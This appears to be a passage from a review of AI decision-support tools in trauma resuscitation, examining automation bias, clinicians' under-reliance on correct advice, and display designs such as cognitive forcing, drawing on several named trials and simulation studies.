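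Six minutes after the patient arrives, a nurse says he looks pale. His heart rate is 112 and his systolic pressure is 108. At nine minutes he can't say what day it is, his heart rate is 126 and his systolic pressure is 98. His shock index has risen from 0.75 to 1.29, well past the cutoff of 1 in the "Red Flag" rule. The table compares a leader who has no score with a leader who relies too heavily on one.

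| At nine minutes | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Perceives | Pallor, confusion, a rising heart rate and a falling pressure | Confusion, a pressure of 98 and a 5% risk; she only half hears the nurse and misses the trend |
| Understands | He is probably bleeding where nobody can see it | He is stable and may have a head injury |
| Anticipates | His pressure will soon collapse | He will be safe in the scanner for ten minutes |
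| Does | Calls for blood and a surgeon | Sends him for a head CT and waits for an alert |

The second leader makes an omission error at nine minutes, when she fails to call for blood because no alert has sounded. Waiting was reasonable when the patient arrived, since he had no signs of bleeding. Her decision to wait at six minutes is debatable, because pain or cold can also make a patient pale.

Suppose she orders blood at 13 minutes, when his pressure collapses. *Addressing Teamwork Delays during Life-Saving Interventions through an Activity Theory-Informed Analysis* cites an estimate that each minute of delay raises the mortality rate by 5% among patients who need massive transfusion. This presumably means 5% of the existing rate, since an increase of five percentage points a minute would make death certain within 20 minutes. If so, the four-minute delay would raise a 20% risk of death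 to about 24% (0.20 × 1.05⁴).

A leader could make the same mistake without the tool by anchoring on the crew's report that the cyclist was stable. Leaders who use the tool could avoid the mistake by checking what the 5% is based on, which is a blood pressure taken at the roadside.

### Displays that add to awareness

Some developers expect their tools to improve situational awareness, and the device in AI-TRiPS, a trial in trauma care, is described as an aid to it. Team members often say a finding only once, in a noisy room, while the leader is listening to somebody else. If the nurse's remark about the cyclist's color appears on a screen with the time, the leader can still find it three minutes later when the cyclist becomes confused. A graph of his systolic pressure at 118, 108 and 98 shows a steady fall, although none of the readings is alarming for a young man in pain. When Mastrianni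 and colleagues tested displays that gathered information during a case, some clinicians used them to spot abnormal findings and check their own reasoning.

In *Designing a human-centred, AI equipped, digital decision support interface*, a London group (Buchanan and Perkins, 2024) observed ambulance crews and the trauma teams at two hospitals to guide the design of an AI system. They suspected that the existing trauma alert, which reaches the hospital before the patient does, gives too little information to estimate the risk of trauma-induced coagulopathy.

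*Digital trauma handover* (2025), an entry in the ISRCTN trial register, describes the group's next study, at the Royal London Hospital. The system sends injuries, vital signs and treatments directly from London's Air Ambulance to the hospital. The researchers planned to include 60 clinicians and 300 air ambulance callouts. The study tests a better supply of information rather than AI advice, but the researchers intend to use the findings to develop AI decision support later.

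Its main outcomes are how usable the clinicians find the system, how much mental effort they report and what they say in interviews. Situational awareness is not a listed outcome. For the closest one, immediately after each resuscitation, clinicians estimate the patient's chances of dying in hospital, having coagulopathy and bleeding significantly, and the researchers compare these estimates with what happened. This comes close to measuring projection, but the clinicians have already seen how the patient responded to treatment, so their estimates can't show what they expected while they were deciding. The entry, last edited in July 2025, gives no results.

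Someone also has to enter the information that a display shows, which takes attention. *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system* reports on TraumaFlow, which guides teams through the treatment of severely injured patients and records what they do. In real emergencies, its records were more complete than earlier paper ones, but the clinicians did not rate their workload significantly lower. The sample was small, and the two groups differed in their patients and, to some extent, their doctors. The more complete records might mean that the team knew more during the resuscitation or only that someone entered more data.

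Other tools are meant to help with projection. *Future perspectives of higher standards for trauma teams' organization, support, and evaluation* describes Prescience, an AI system that could predict low blood oxygen during surgery up to five minutes ahead, and argues that similar warnings would help trauma teams. Prescience continuously updated its risk score and showed the reasons for it. A bleeding score that also updated continuously would not have stayed at 5% for the cyclist.

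Alerts may also break a clinician's fixation. Boitor and colleagues make this case for early warning scores, which combine several vital signs and trigger an alert at a set threshold. The clinician no longer has to track every number, and the alert can interrupt her when she has fixed on the wrong problem. Their argument is largely theoretical, and it assumes that the alert sounds. If it doesn't, as happened with the cyclist, a leader who relies on the system to track the numbers is worse off than before.

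### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have measured trauma clinicians' situational awareness with both correct and wrong AI advice, although a small simulation study may exist. Researchers have paused trauma simulations to measure awareness, but they did not give the participants AI advice. Festor and colleagues gave doctors both correct and wrong AI advice and tracked their eye movements, but they studied intensive care rather than trauma and did not test what the doctors understood or expected. The 2023 warning's claim about situational awareness is therefore still a prediction.

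Researchers could test it by running the cyclist's case with a correct score, a wrong score and no score, and freezing the simulation shortly after he becomes confused. If leaders with the wrong score could not report that he was pale, the tool would have affected what they noticed. If they reported the pallor but still expected him to remain stable, they would have noticed the warning sign but discounted it.

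## What studies of trauma clinicians have found

Wrong AI advice makes doctors in several other specialties less accurate, but the little evidence from trauma clinicians suggests that their problem is failing to use correct advice. In an experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, clinicians rarely gave up a right answer when an AI system recommended a wrong one, but they also usually kept a wrong answer when the system recommended the right one. The numbers were small and the advice came late, so the experiment is only weak evidence that trauma teams would resist a wrong bleeding score that reaches them before the patient arrives.

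### Twelve injured children and a countdown

Mastrianni and colleagues recruited 35 clinicians from six American hospital systems. Twenty worked in surgery (most of them as residents), ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care. All had completed the standard course in trauma life support.

Each clinician worked online through 12 cases adapted from real resuscitations of injured children. A recorded voice gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings, much as a team leader would hear them, while a monitor showed the vital signs. The recordings lasted 90 seconds on average, and a countdown clock allowed 30 seconds more. By the end of that time, the clinician had to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or any of three other life-saving interventions. The researchers analyzed only the decisions about transfusion and brain surgery, 24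 per clinician. They excluded one clinician whose videos had failed, which left 816 decisions by 34 clinicians.

Three of the 12 cases came without AI support. Three came with an information synthesis display, which listed the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. The other six had the same display, but when the recording ended it also showed a risk prediction and a recommendation for or against each treatment. The researchers set these recommendations themselves so that each clinician saw nine right ones and three wrong ones. They told the clinicians that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

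The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, picking children whom a statistical model had placed near the boundary for needing blood or brain surgery. They attached the wrong recommendations to these borderline decisions so that the mistakes would look realistic. To determine which children needed blood, two physicians independently reviewed each chart, and the researchers dropped the four of 28 candidate cases on which they disagreed. For brain surgery, the researchers treated what the child's surgeons had actually done as the right answer. Some of the answers they marked wrong may therefore have been defensible.

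### Did the recommendations help?

Clinicians were more likely to decide correctly when AI gave them information and recommendations than when they had no AI support. The odds ratio was 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70), so the odds of a correct decision were 80% higher. Accuracy rose by less, from roughly 56% of decisions to roughly 65%.

Information alone had no statistically significant effect (odds ratio 1.26, 0.79 to 1.98), but the interval includes a benefit as large as the one from recommendations. Mastrianni and colleagues also found no significant difference when they compared the two displays directly (1.44, 0.96 to 2.14). The clinicians saw twice as many cases with recommendations as with information alone, which made an effect of the recommendations easier to detect. Neither display slowed the clinicians down.

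It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the recommendations. The clinicians settled most of their answers while the recording was still playing, and Mastrianni and colleagues report accuracy separately for these early answers:

| Share of final answers that were right | Settled during the recording | Settled after it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI support | 56% | 55% |
| Information alone | 55% | 65% |
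| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

The two AI displays worked in the same way until the recording ended. Early answers were right 64% of the time in the cases that later showed a recommendation and 55% of the time in the cases that did not. The recommendation can't have caused that gap, because it had not yet appeared. The 64% excludes wrong answers that clinicians later corrected, which raises it, but there were only 16 of them, compared with more than 300 early answers that clinicians did not change. Chance may explain part of the gap, and so may differences between the cases that the statistical model did not capture.

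### Whose minds the advice changed

The 34 clinicians made 408 decisions in the cases with recommendations. In 134 of these, about a third, they answered and moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared.

The clinician was still there to see the advice in the remaining 274 decisions, and had already chosen an answer in most of them. The table sorts these by whether that answer and the advice were right. The totals are sums of the counts that Mastrianni and colleagues report.

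| Clinician's answer before the advice | Advice | Kept the answer | Changed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 51 | 15 | 66 |
| Right | Right | 88 | 15 | 103 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 26 | 1 | 27 |

Clinicians abandoned 2 of 31 correct answers (6%) after receiving wrong advice. That is a low rate on the usual measure of automation bias, but the estimate is imprecise. The 31 decisions were not independent, because the same clinicians made several each. Even if they had been, the data would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 21%.

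Of the 66 wrong answers that correct advice contradicted, the clinicians kept 51 (77%) and corrected 15 (23%). A clinician who copied every recommendation shown would have been right in 203 of the 274 decisions (74%), whereas the actual clinicians were right in 168 (132 + 36), or 61%. In this experiment, under-reliance led to far more wrong decisions than over-reliance did.

Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and gave the same wrong answer in 34 of them, nearly half. But in 26 of those 34, they had already chosen that answer before they saw the advice, so counting every agreement with wrong advice would have greatly overstated automation bias.

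The third row's count of 15 clinicians whose answers went from right to wrong after right advice may be a mistake. If it is correct, right advice was followed by as many new errors as corrections. Mastrianni and colleagues report 69 wrong final answers after right advice, but their breakdown accounts for only 66 (51 + 15). For every other group, they also give the number of clinicians who first answered after seeing the advice. The 15 may belong in that missing category, in which case only three clinicians' answers would have switched from right to wrong. Neither reading affects the 2 of 31 or the 51 of 66.

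Clinicians who had not answered when the advice appeared are more relevant to automation bias, because they had not yet recorded a judgment of their own. Twelve first answers came after a wrong recommendation, and six agreed with it. The advice may have swayed clinicians who were still undecided. But guessing at a borderline case would also produce agreement about half the time, and 12 decisions are too few to distinguish these explanations.

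### Stubbornness or distrust?

Mastrianni and colleagues offer several reasons why clinicians may have kept their wrong answers. Earlier studies found that people accept recommendations less often when they have already made a decision. Experts may also rely on a system less than lay people do, and many participants said they worried about relying too much on the system.

People under a countdown may seldom change any answer, which would be a simpler explanation for the counts. The clinicians changed 33 of the 227 answers in the table, or about one in seven. Someone who never changed an answer would score 0% for over-reliance and 100% for under-reliance, whatever they thought of AI.

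The timing of the advice also made over-reliance less likely. In about half of decisions, clinicians chose a first answer before they heard any findings from the physical examination. People under time pressure tend to stick with whichever answer came first, which here was usually their own. Mastrianni and colleagues did not test early advice, such as a score that the team leader sees before the patient arrives.

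The simulated system was wrong a quarter of the time, and the clinicians knew it could be wrong, so they may have been warier than they would be of a more reliable tool. They also made their decisions alone, from recordings. All six hospital systems had top-level trauma centers, whose staff see many severe injuries. Doctors at a small rural hospital may be less confident in their first answer and have more reason to abandon it.

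### What the clinicians feared

The participants worried about over-reliance more than their behavior seems to justify. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. When Mastrianni and colleagues asked about using such a system with real patients, participants often mentioned bias and over-reliance.

One surgical resident thought people quickly start to anchor on the AI without noticing. As a junior trainee, the resident felt more like a pupil of the system than a check on it, and expected to be more afraid of contradicting it in a real resuscitation. The resident had "no idea how accurate it is" but assumed the developers had trained it on the best standard. Another surgical resident was less worried, because doctors already have practice disagreeing with test results.

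Senior doctors were divided as well. One emergency physician found it useful when a recommendation conflicted with the physician's own plan, even if the AI was wrong, because it forced a pause for thought. A surgeon found the same experience "discomfiting" and said it led to second-guessing. The surgeon trusted colleagues because their training was familiar, but did not know how the AI had been trained. Another emergency physician had changed some answers after seeing the AI's advice and was not always sure the changes were right.

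Before the experiment, Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed nine emergency physicians about early versions of the displays. The physicians wanted clear advice, and one complained that "medium risk" didn't make clear whether the system was recommending treatment. But they were also concerned about the legal consequences of disagreeing with the system, particularly if the hospital stored its recommendation in the patient's record. Some participants in the experiment said that overruling the system might also make colleagues distrust them.

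The experiment did not reproduce the pressures behind these fears. Nobody could sue the participants, no consultant was supervising the residents, and no record would show that they had overruled a machine. If those pressures make doctors follow advice against their own judgment, an anonymous online study would miss the effect. The figure of 2 in 31 could therefore be too low for a real resuscitation room, although the clinicians' predictions about their own behavior are not strong evidence that it is.

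Few participants had similar worries about the information display, which one described as "pretty objective". Another pointed out that it could emphasize the wrong finding. Clinicians may be less alert to that kind of error, which matters when deciding whether a system should show information or make recommendations.

### How often clinicians miss major bleeding

Clinicians who keep their own answer make a mistake only if the tool's answer is better. The researchers designed the experiment so that it usually was. Real tools don't have access to the right answer, so whether clinicians should rely on them depends on how accurate the tools are compared with the clinicians.

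In *Identification of major hemorrhage in trauma patients in the prehospital setting*, Wohlgemut, Pisirir and colleagues (2024) measured how well expert clinicians identify major bleeding without a decision-support tool. They reviewed the records of 947 adults whom London's Air Ambulance had treated in 2019 and 2020 and taken to one major trauma center. At the scene, the air ambulance doctor had decided whether to activate the major hemorrhage protocol, which makes the hospital prepare blood, senior staff and an operating room. The researchers counted patients as having major bleeding if they received at least three units of red cells within any one hour during the first day.

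| | Major bleeding | No major bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor activated the protocol | 97 | 45 |
| Doctor did not | 41 | 764 |

The doctors recognized major bleeding in 97 of the 138 patients who had it, a sensitivity of 70%, and correctly ruled it out in 94% of the others. This fits the estimate that clinical impression misses up to 30% of patients who need a massive transfusion. The doctors were more likely to miss bleeding in patients with penetrating wounds, and the odds of a miss were four times as high in patients with major abdominal injuries, such as the motorcyclist's torn spleen.

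Missing the bleeding was associated with about three times the odds of death, after adjustment for factors such as age, blood pressure and consciousness. The confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 9.7, so the true odds ratio could be much smaller or larger.

Both error rates depend on who received blood, which the doctors' decisions influenced. Activating the protocol brings blood to the bedside, and some patients may have reached three units partly because blood was available. That would make the doctors look more accurate than they were. A patient who bled to death before the third unit would be counted as not having had major bleeding. Ultrasound was also not yet standard on these flights, and doctors who now use it may do better.

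### Tools against clinicians

Published results for bleeding models look far better than this. Bignami and colleagues cite a review by Oakley and colleagues of 25 such models, in which some types had an AUC above 0.9. But most of those studies lacked external validation, and an AUC from old records doesn't show that a model would beat the doctor at the scene, because that requires comparing the two on the same patients.

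Marsden and colleagues compared a model's predictions of trauma-induced coagulopathy with those of clinicians at two air ambulance sites in the south of England in the first half of 2019. The model was a Bayesian network, which links possible causes and effects by probabilities and can combine data with medical knowledge. According to BMJ, 51 expert clinicians made 184 assessments of 135 patients, of whom 26 developed coagulopathy. The model's AUC was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.95) and the clinicians' was 0.83 (0.74 to 0.92), a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.33).

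The model was better calibrated, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often coagulopathy occurred. A leader who ranks patients by risk as well as the model does could still benefit from that. If she puts a patient's risk at 60% when it is 20%, she may order blood that the patient doesn't need.

The researchers also examined how the clinicians' predictions changed with the model's help. The 2025 paper concludes that assisted predictions "showed potential for improvement". *The Impact of a Bayesian Network for Pre-Hospital Decision-Support after Trauma* (Marsden, 2020), a doctoral thesis that appears to cover the same study, states more plainly that the clinicians' performance did not improve after they saw the model's output, although they found the decisions easier.

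Easier decisions help roadside crews, who have much else to think about. But greater ease without greater accuracy could also be an early sign of complacency, if clinicians feel less need to check the advice. An unchanged average doesn't show whether this is happening, because average performance would stay about the same if the advice corrected ten assessments and spoiled ten others, or if everyone ignored it.

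The thesis also compares clinicians' decisions to activate the major hemorrhage protocol with the predictions of an earlier version of the model. At the same specificity, the clinicians identified 86% of the patients who needed it and the model identified 96%, but the difference was again not significant (p = 0.13). The clinicians' 86% is well above the 70% found in London, which shows how much such figures vary with the patients and the definition of need.

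#### ShockMatrix

The French ShockMatrix model did not outperform trauma leaders in its first hospital test. *Pilot deployment of a machine-learning enhanced prediction of need for hemorrhage resuscitation* describes how developers trained and tested the model on the registry records of 28,614 patients, then tested a smartphone app for three months in 2022. When the ambulance service announced a patient, the trauma leader entered nine items, such as the lowest blood pressure and the hemoglobin from a finger prick, and predicted, yes or no, whether the patient would need treatment for major bleeding. Entering the data took less than two minutes.

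The pilot included 139 patients, of whom 22 needed that treatment.

| | Trauma leaders | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 64% | 50% |
| Specificity | 79% | 85% |
| Share of "yes" predictions that were right | 37% | 39% |

The difference in sensitivity amounts to three patients (14 against 11 of the 22), so the pilot can't show which was better, and its developers say they did not design it to. The pilot does suggest that good results on registry data may not hold up in later use. On a score that gives much more weight to finding bleeding patients than to avoiding false alarms, the model dropped from 0.76 in the registry to 0.49 in the pilot. Patients in the pilot had less severe injuries on average and more of them had penetrating wounds, which may account for some of the drop.

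About six in ten of the model's "yes" predictions were false alarms. The developers accepted this by setting the threshold for a "yes" at a risk of only 11%, because missing a patient in shock is worse than preparing for one who turns out to be stable. In daily use, though, so many false alarms could lead clinicians to ignore correct alarms too.

The trauma leaders in the pilot never saw the model's predictions, so the pilot provides no evidence about reliance. The developers withheld the predictions for legal and regulatory reasons and because they thought it too early to let an untested model influence care. In the larger ShockMatrix study, which Tobias Gauss and Julie Josse discussed for BIDMC in July 2026, the researchers again compared the model's predictions with clinicians'. Comparing separate predictions can show who predicts better, but not how seeing the model's prediction affects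 a leader's judgment, however many patients the study includes.

These comparisons weaken the case that the clinicians in the American experiment were too stubborn. The simulated system gave correct advice 75% of the time, on cases that clinicians working alone got right about 56% of the time. No real tool has been shown to outperform trauma experts by that much on the same patients. If a tool is only about as accurate as the leader, she loses little accuracy on average by keeping her own answer. It would help her most to know which patients she and the tool each tend to get wrong, but these studies are too small to show this.

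### A paper form in Ghana

Decision support can improve trauma care without using AI or suggesting a diagnosis. *Standardized trauma intake form with clinical decision support prompts improves care* (2023) reports a trial at eight smaller hospitals in Ghana, where non-specialists treat injured patients without a trauma team. The researchers adapted the World Health Organization's trauma checklist into an intake form with prompts for clinicians to follow during initial care.

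The study used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital starts with its usual care and switches to the new method at a different time. Over 17.5 months, research assistants in the emergency units observed the care of 4,077 patients, about half of them before the switch. Performance improved on 14 of 16 measures of initial care. Staff assessed the airway in 98.4% of patients after the switch, up from 72.9% before it, and breathing in 96.8%, up from 62.1%.

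The evidence that the form saved lives is less solid. Among 302 patients who arrived with low blood pressure or reduced consciousness, mortality fell from 17.7% to 12.1% after the switch, a cut of about 36% in the odds of death. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.56) would mean that the form cut those odds by 90%. Only about 47 of these patients died, 33 before the switch and 14 after it, so the estimated size of the benefit depends heavily on the statistical model.

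The form prompts clinicians to examine the patient, for example by assessing breathing. A bleeding score can instead give them a reason not to look, which is the automation bias that critics of trauma AI fear. The form could still cause omission errors if clinicians stopped checking anything it did not mention. It would probably help less in a London trauma center, where teams already perform these checks routinely.

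### AI-TRiPS

The London trial AI-TRiPS (Artificial Intelligence in Trauma Risk Prediction System, NCT07634185) could provide the first evidence from real resuscitations of how AI predictions change trauma clinicians' judgments. Nigel Tai of Queen Mary University of London, who also worked on the air ambulance studies by Marsden and Wohlgemut, leads the trial. The University of Aberdeen, a project partner, puts its cost at £1.8 million, funded by a US Department of Defense medical research program.

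Syfrah (2026), a copy of the registry record, describes a dashboard that shows the hospital team live data from the ambulance service before the patient arrives. It also shows the predicted probabilities of death, trauma-induced coagulopathy, red cell transfusion and acute kidney injury. The University of Aberdeen adds that the system gives guidance on managing these risks, which the registry record does not mention. This difference matters for studying reliance, because it is easier to tell whether a doctor followed an instruction than whether a probability influenced her decision.

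The trial will take place at London's four major trauma centers and uses the same stepped-wedge design as the one in Ghana. Each center will switch to the dashboard at a randomly chosen time. The patients are people aged 16 or over whom London's Air Ambulance brings in, and the clinicians are the senior doctors who make the decisions.

Immediately after the initial resuscitation, the doctor estimates the patient's risk of death, coagulopathy and kidney injury from 0 to 100%, and how many units of red cells the patient will need in the first 24 hours. The doctor also rates their confidence in these predictions and the mental effort they took. These ratings and the accuracy of the predictions are the primary outcomes. Secondary outcomes include the appropriateness of decisions, time pressure, care processes, safety and what happens to the patients.

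DataLookout's *Clinical Evaluation of an AI Risk Prediction System (AI-TRiPS)*, another copy of the record, lists a target of 1,200 participants. The trial was due to start on June 1, 2026, finish collecting its main data in June 2027, and end in December 2027. It was not yet recruiting when the record was last updated on June 8, 2026.

#### What it can show about automation bias

The trial can show whether doctors treating real patients under real pressure predict better with the dashboard than without it, and whether they become more confident than their accuracy justifies. If confidence rises and effort falls but accuracy stays the same, the hospital results will match those in Marsden's thesis, where decisions became easier but no better.

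Automation bias itself will be harder to detect. The researchers plan to measure accuracy mainly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. If a patient develops coagulopathy, a doctor who predicted 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and a doctor who predicted 20% scores 0.64.

An average like this can improve even when the tool misleads doctors about some patients. Suppose doctors score 0.15 without the dashboard. With it, they improve to 0.10 for the 90% of patients whose risk the tool predicts well, but worsen to 0.35 for the other 10%. Their average is then 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.125, which is better than 0.15, so the dashboard would count as a success.

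The dashboard also shows its predictions before the patient arrives, so there will be no record of the doctors' earlier judgments to show whether the tool changed them. Because the doctors write down their estimates only after the resuscitation, a leader could follow a wrong score for ten minutes, realize her mistake and still give an accurate estimate.

The researchers could partly solve the problem by also calculating the tool's predictions for patients in the standard-care periods, without showing them to anyone. They could then take the patients for whom the tool was badly wrong and compare doctors who saw its prediction with doctors who did not. If the doctors who saw it did worse, the tool misled them. With four hospitals and perhaps few large errors, the comparison might be too imprecise to detect a modest effect, but it would be the first of its kind with real trauma patients.

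## Which display designs reduce over-reliance

Every prediction tool is sometimes wrong, and the design of its display affects whether a team leader notices the error. Designers can leave out the recommendation, delay it, hide doubtful predictions, or add warnings and reasons. Most of these changes are meant to make clinicians think for themselves, but they can also slow clinicians down or lead them to reject good advice. Rejecting good advice is a serious problem in trauma care. In the experiment with injured children, clinicians kept 51 of 66 wrong answers after seeing the right recommendation.

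### Information without a recommendation

An information synthesis display shows the team's findings without giving the leader an answer to copy. In the interviews Mastrianni and colleagues used to design their displays, several emergency physicians preferred mock-ups that showed abnormalities and changes over time. The final version therefore showed the number and severity of abnormal findings and used color to mark changes in vital signs.

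Although the display of information alone did not slow clinicians down, it did not clearly improve their decisions. Information with a recommendation did, but this does not show that trauma teams need recommendations. In the cases that included them, clinicians were not significantly more accurate when the recommendation was right than when it was wrong (p = 0.47). If the advice itself had produced the improvement, right advice should have helped more than wrong advice. The experiment may have been too small to detect that difference, and many clinicians had settled on an answer before any recommendation appeared.

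A display of findings can also mislead by omission. Suppose the motorcyclist's screen shows a clear airway, normal breathing and a normal oxygen level, but nobody has done the ultrasound yet. The screen looks reassuring because it lists only what the team has found. Mastrianni and colleagues acknowledge that their displays left out information the team had not yet collected, and they suggest showing what is missing. The motorcyclist's screen could do this with a line reading "ultrasound not done", which would take a second to read.

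Leaving out the recommendation may also help people learn. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which lay people made decisions about nutrition. Those who saw only the AI's explanations learned from them, while those who made a decision and then saw a recommendation did not. If the same is true of doctors, a display without recommendations would suit a trauma leader who goes weeks without a massive transfusion and has to learn from each one.

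Some designs give more than information but stop short of a recommendation. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 250 physicians write treatment plans for difficult cancer cases. Some of the AI support consisted of conditional strategies, which set out several options and the findings that would rule each one in or out. Plans averaged 53 out of 100 without help, 61 with information retrieved from a medical knowledge base and 66 with the conditional strategies. The score measured how many of a case's clinical requirements the plan covered, so a physician could raise it by copying the AI's list, which makes it a poor measure of over-reliance.

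A trauma version would have to be much shorter, such as "operating room if pressure stays below 90 after the first unit". It would at least show the team leader when to change the plan, which a recommendation alone does not.

Another design names only the treatments to avoid. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a randomized experiment that gave critical care physicians one of three types of advice: one recommended treatment, two or three to consider, or the treatments with the highest estimated risk of death, labeled as options to avoid. The researchers expected that physicians leaning toward a high-risk treatment would reconsider. For the motorcyclist, such a display might warn against the CT scanner and let the leader choose among the other options.

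### Deciding before the advice appears

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes the user think before accepting advice. The idea came from fields such as medicine and aviation. In medicine, a "diagnostic time-out" makes a doctor pause and consider alternatives. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing as a way to reduce over-reliance on AI.

The 199 participants were online workers who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, participants had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or give their own answer first. The table shows how well they chose the ingredient to remove.

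| | No AI | AI and explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut over-reliance by a quarter, and the three designs did not differ significantly from one another. But people without any AI still did best on the meals that the AI got wrong, and the forcing designs did not significantly improve accuracy across all meals.

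The overall figure barely changed because forcing also seems to have made people reject some good advice. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that, on meals where the suggestion was right, people chose correctly roughly 72% of the time when they saw the AI immediately and 67% with forcing. This gap could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing would have no net effect on accuracy when about one suggestion in five is wrong. With a tool that is wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points (0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 19).

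A trauma center could still accept that loss if the display prevented missed bleeds and the errors it added were unneeded units of blood. The center would need data from trauma clinicians to find out, because results from a task about choosing ingredients are a poor guide to how often trauma team leaders would reject a good bleeding score.

Forcing designs also helped some people more than others. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% among participants who enjoy demanding thinking, and from 50% to 37% among the rest, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chooses a display based on staff preference may therefore choose one that makes errors harder to catch.

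The time lost to an enforced delay depends on what the leader does while she waits. Clinicians in the pediatric trauma experiment had only 30 seconds left after the recording ended, so a 30-second delay would have used all of it. But a tool could hold back its score for 30 seconds while the leader listens to the crew's report, without delaying anything. She could also state a provisional decision aloud, such as "I think he's bleeding, get blood ready", which takes a few seconds and tells the team what she is thinking.

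A form that asks a trauma clinician to justify overruling the tool would be much harder to fit in. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists, who usually have more time than a trauma team, objected to such steps because they added work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, notes that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

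### A first or a second opinion

Asking for the clinician's decision first is the form of cognitive forcing that researchers have tested most directly on doctors. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared it with showing the AI's opinion first. Seventy doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its diagnoses with the doctor's and comment on both.

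Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using conventional references, then pasted their answers into the system, read its analysis and kept or revised them. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% on their final answers, a difference that was not significant. The second group's answers scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis, and the AI alone scored 87%.

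On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 points higher than those who decided first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). So deciding first brought no benefit in this trial and may have done some harm. But Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice. When an AI is usually right, doctors will score higher with whichever order leads them to follow it more. If deciding first protects doctors from wrong advice, it could produce lower scores in such a trial and still be safer with a less accurate tool.

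When doctors answered first and then used the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8% of all cases). Part of the improvement may have come from taking a second look, which the study can't rule out because no group reconsidered its answers without AI.

The doctor's answers also influenced the AI's. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see how often the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's. It did so in 3% of the cases where the AI went first and 48% of those where it had already received the doctor's answers, even though the researchers had told it to analyze the case independently. A doctor may therefore mistake the AI's repetition of her own diagnosis for independent confirmation.

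A conventional bleeding model calculates a score from the patient's data, so the leader's opinion does not affect it. That opinion might influence a language model that processes audio from the resuscitation. The designer could avoid this by having the model complete and store its analysis before it receives the leader's view, even if the leader sees the result later.

Cases took an average of 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 with it second, a difference that was not significant. When the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. It is unclear from other studies whether language models save doctors time. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled three studies and found an average difference of 0.4 minutes, with a confidence interval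 from about 4 minutes faster to 5 minutes slower. That range is too wide to help a team that has 25 minutes.

### Early advice or well-informed advice

In Everett's trial, the case information was complete before anyone gave an opinion. The same is usually true in radiology and pathology, where an AI system can analyze the whole image before the doctor opens it. In a resuscitation, the tool gets most of its information at the same time as the team, or later. Mastrianni and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and time. Early advice can still change what the team does but rests on few findings, while later advice rests on more but may come after the leader has decided.

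In this example, where all the percentages are invented, leaders decide whether to transfuse patients like the motorcyclist. Working alone, they decide correctly 70% of the time. Those who have already decided when the advice arrives never change their minds, and those who are still undecided always follow it.

| Minutes after arrival | Findings available to the tool | Tool is right | Leaders who have already decided | Final decisions that are right |
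|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Crew's readings | 65% | 0% | 65% |
| 5 | Primary survey and ultrasound added | 80% | 40% | 76% |
| 15 | Blood tests and response to treatment added | 90% | 90% | 72% |

At minute 0 every leader follows the tool, which is less accurate than she is, so its advice does harm. At minute 15 the tool is most accurate, but only one leader in ten is still undecided, so leaders are right 72% of the time (0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 90%). The advice helps most at minute 5, even though the tool is less accurate then than at minute 15.

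The last column also leaves out the harm of waiting. If each minute of delay raises the risk of death by a relative 5%, the estimate used earlier for the cyclist, a patient with a 20% risk at minute 5 would have a risk of about 33% at minute 15. A leader who waits until the tool is more certain could lose more from the delay than she gains in accuracy.

In practice, trauma team leaders don't copy every score or ignore every late one, so the best time to show a score will differ from tool to tool. Developers could estimate it by recording when leaders decide and how accurate the tool is at each minute. Most published models report only one accuracy figure for one set of inputs, which is not enough to make this estimate.

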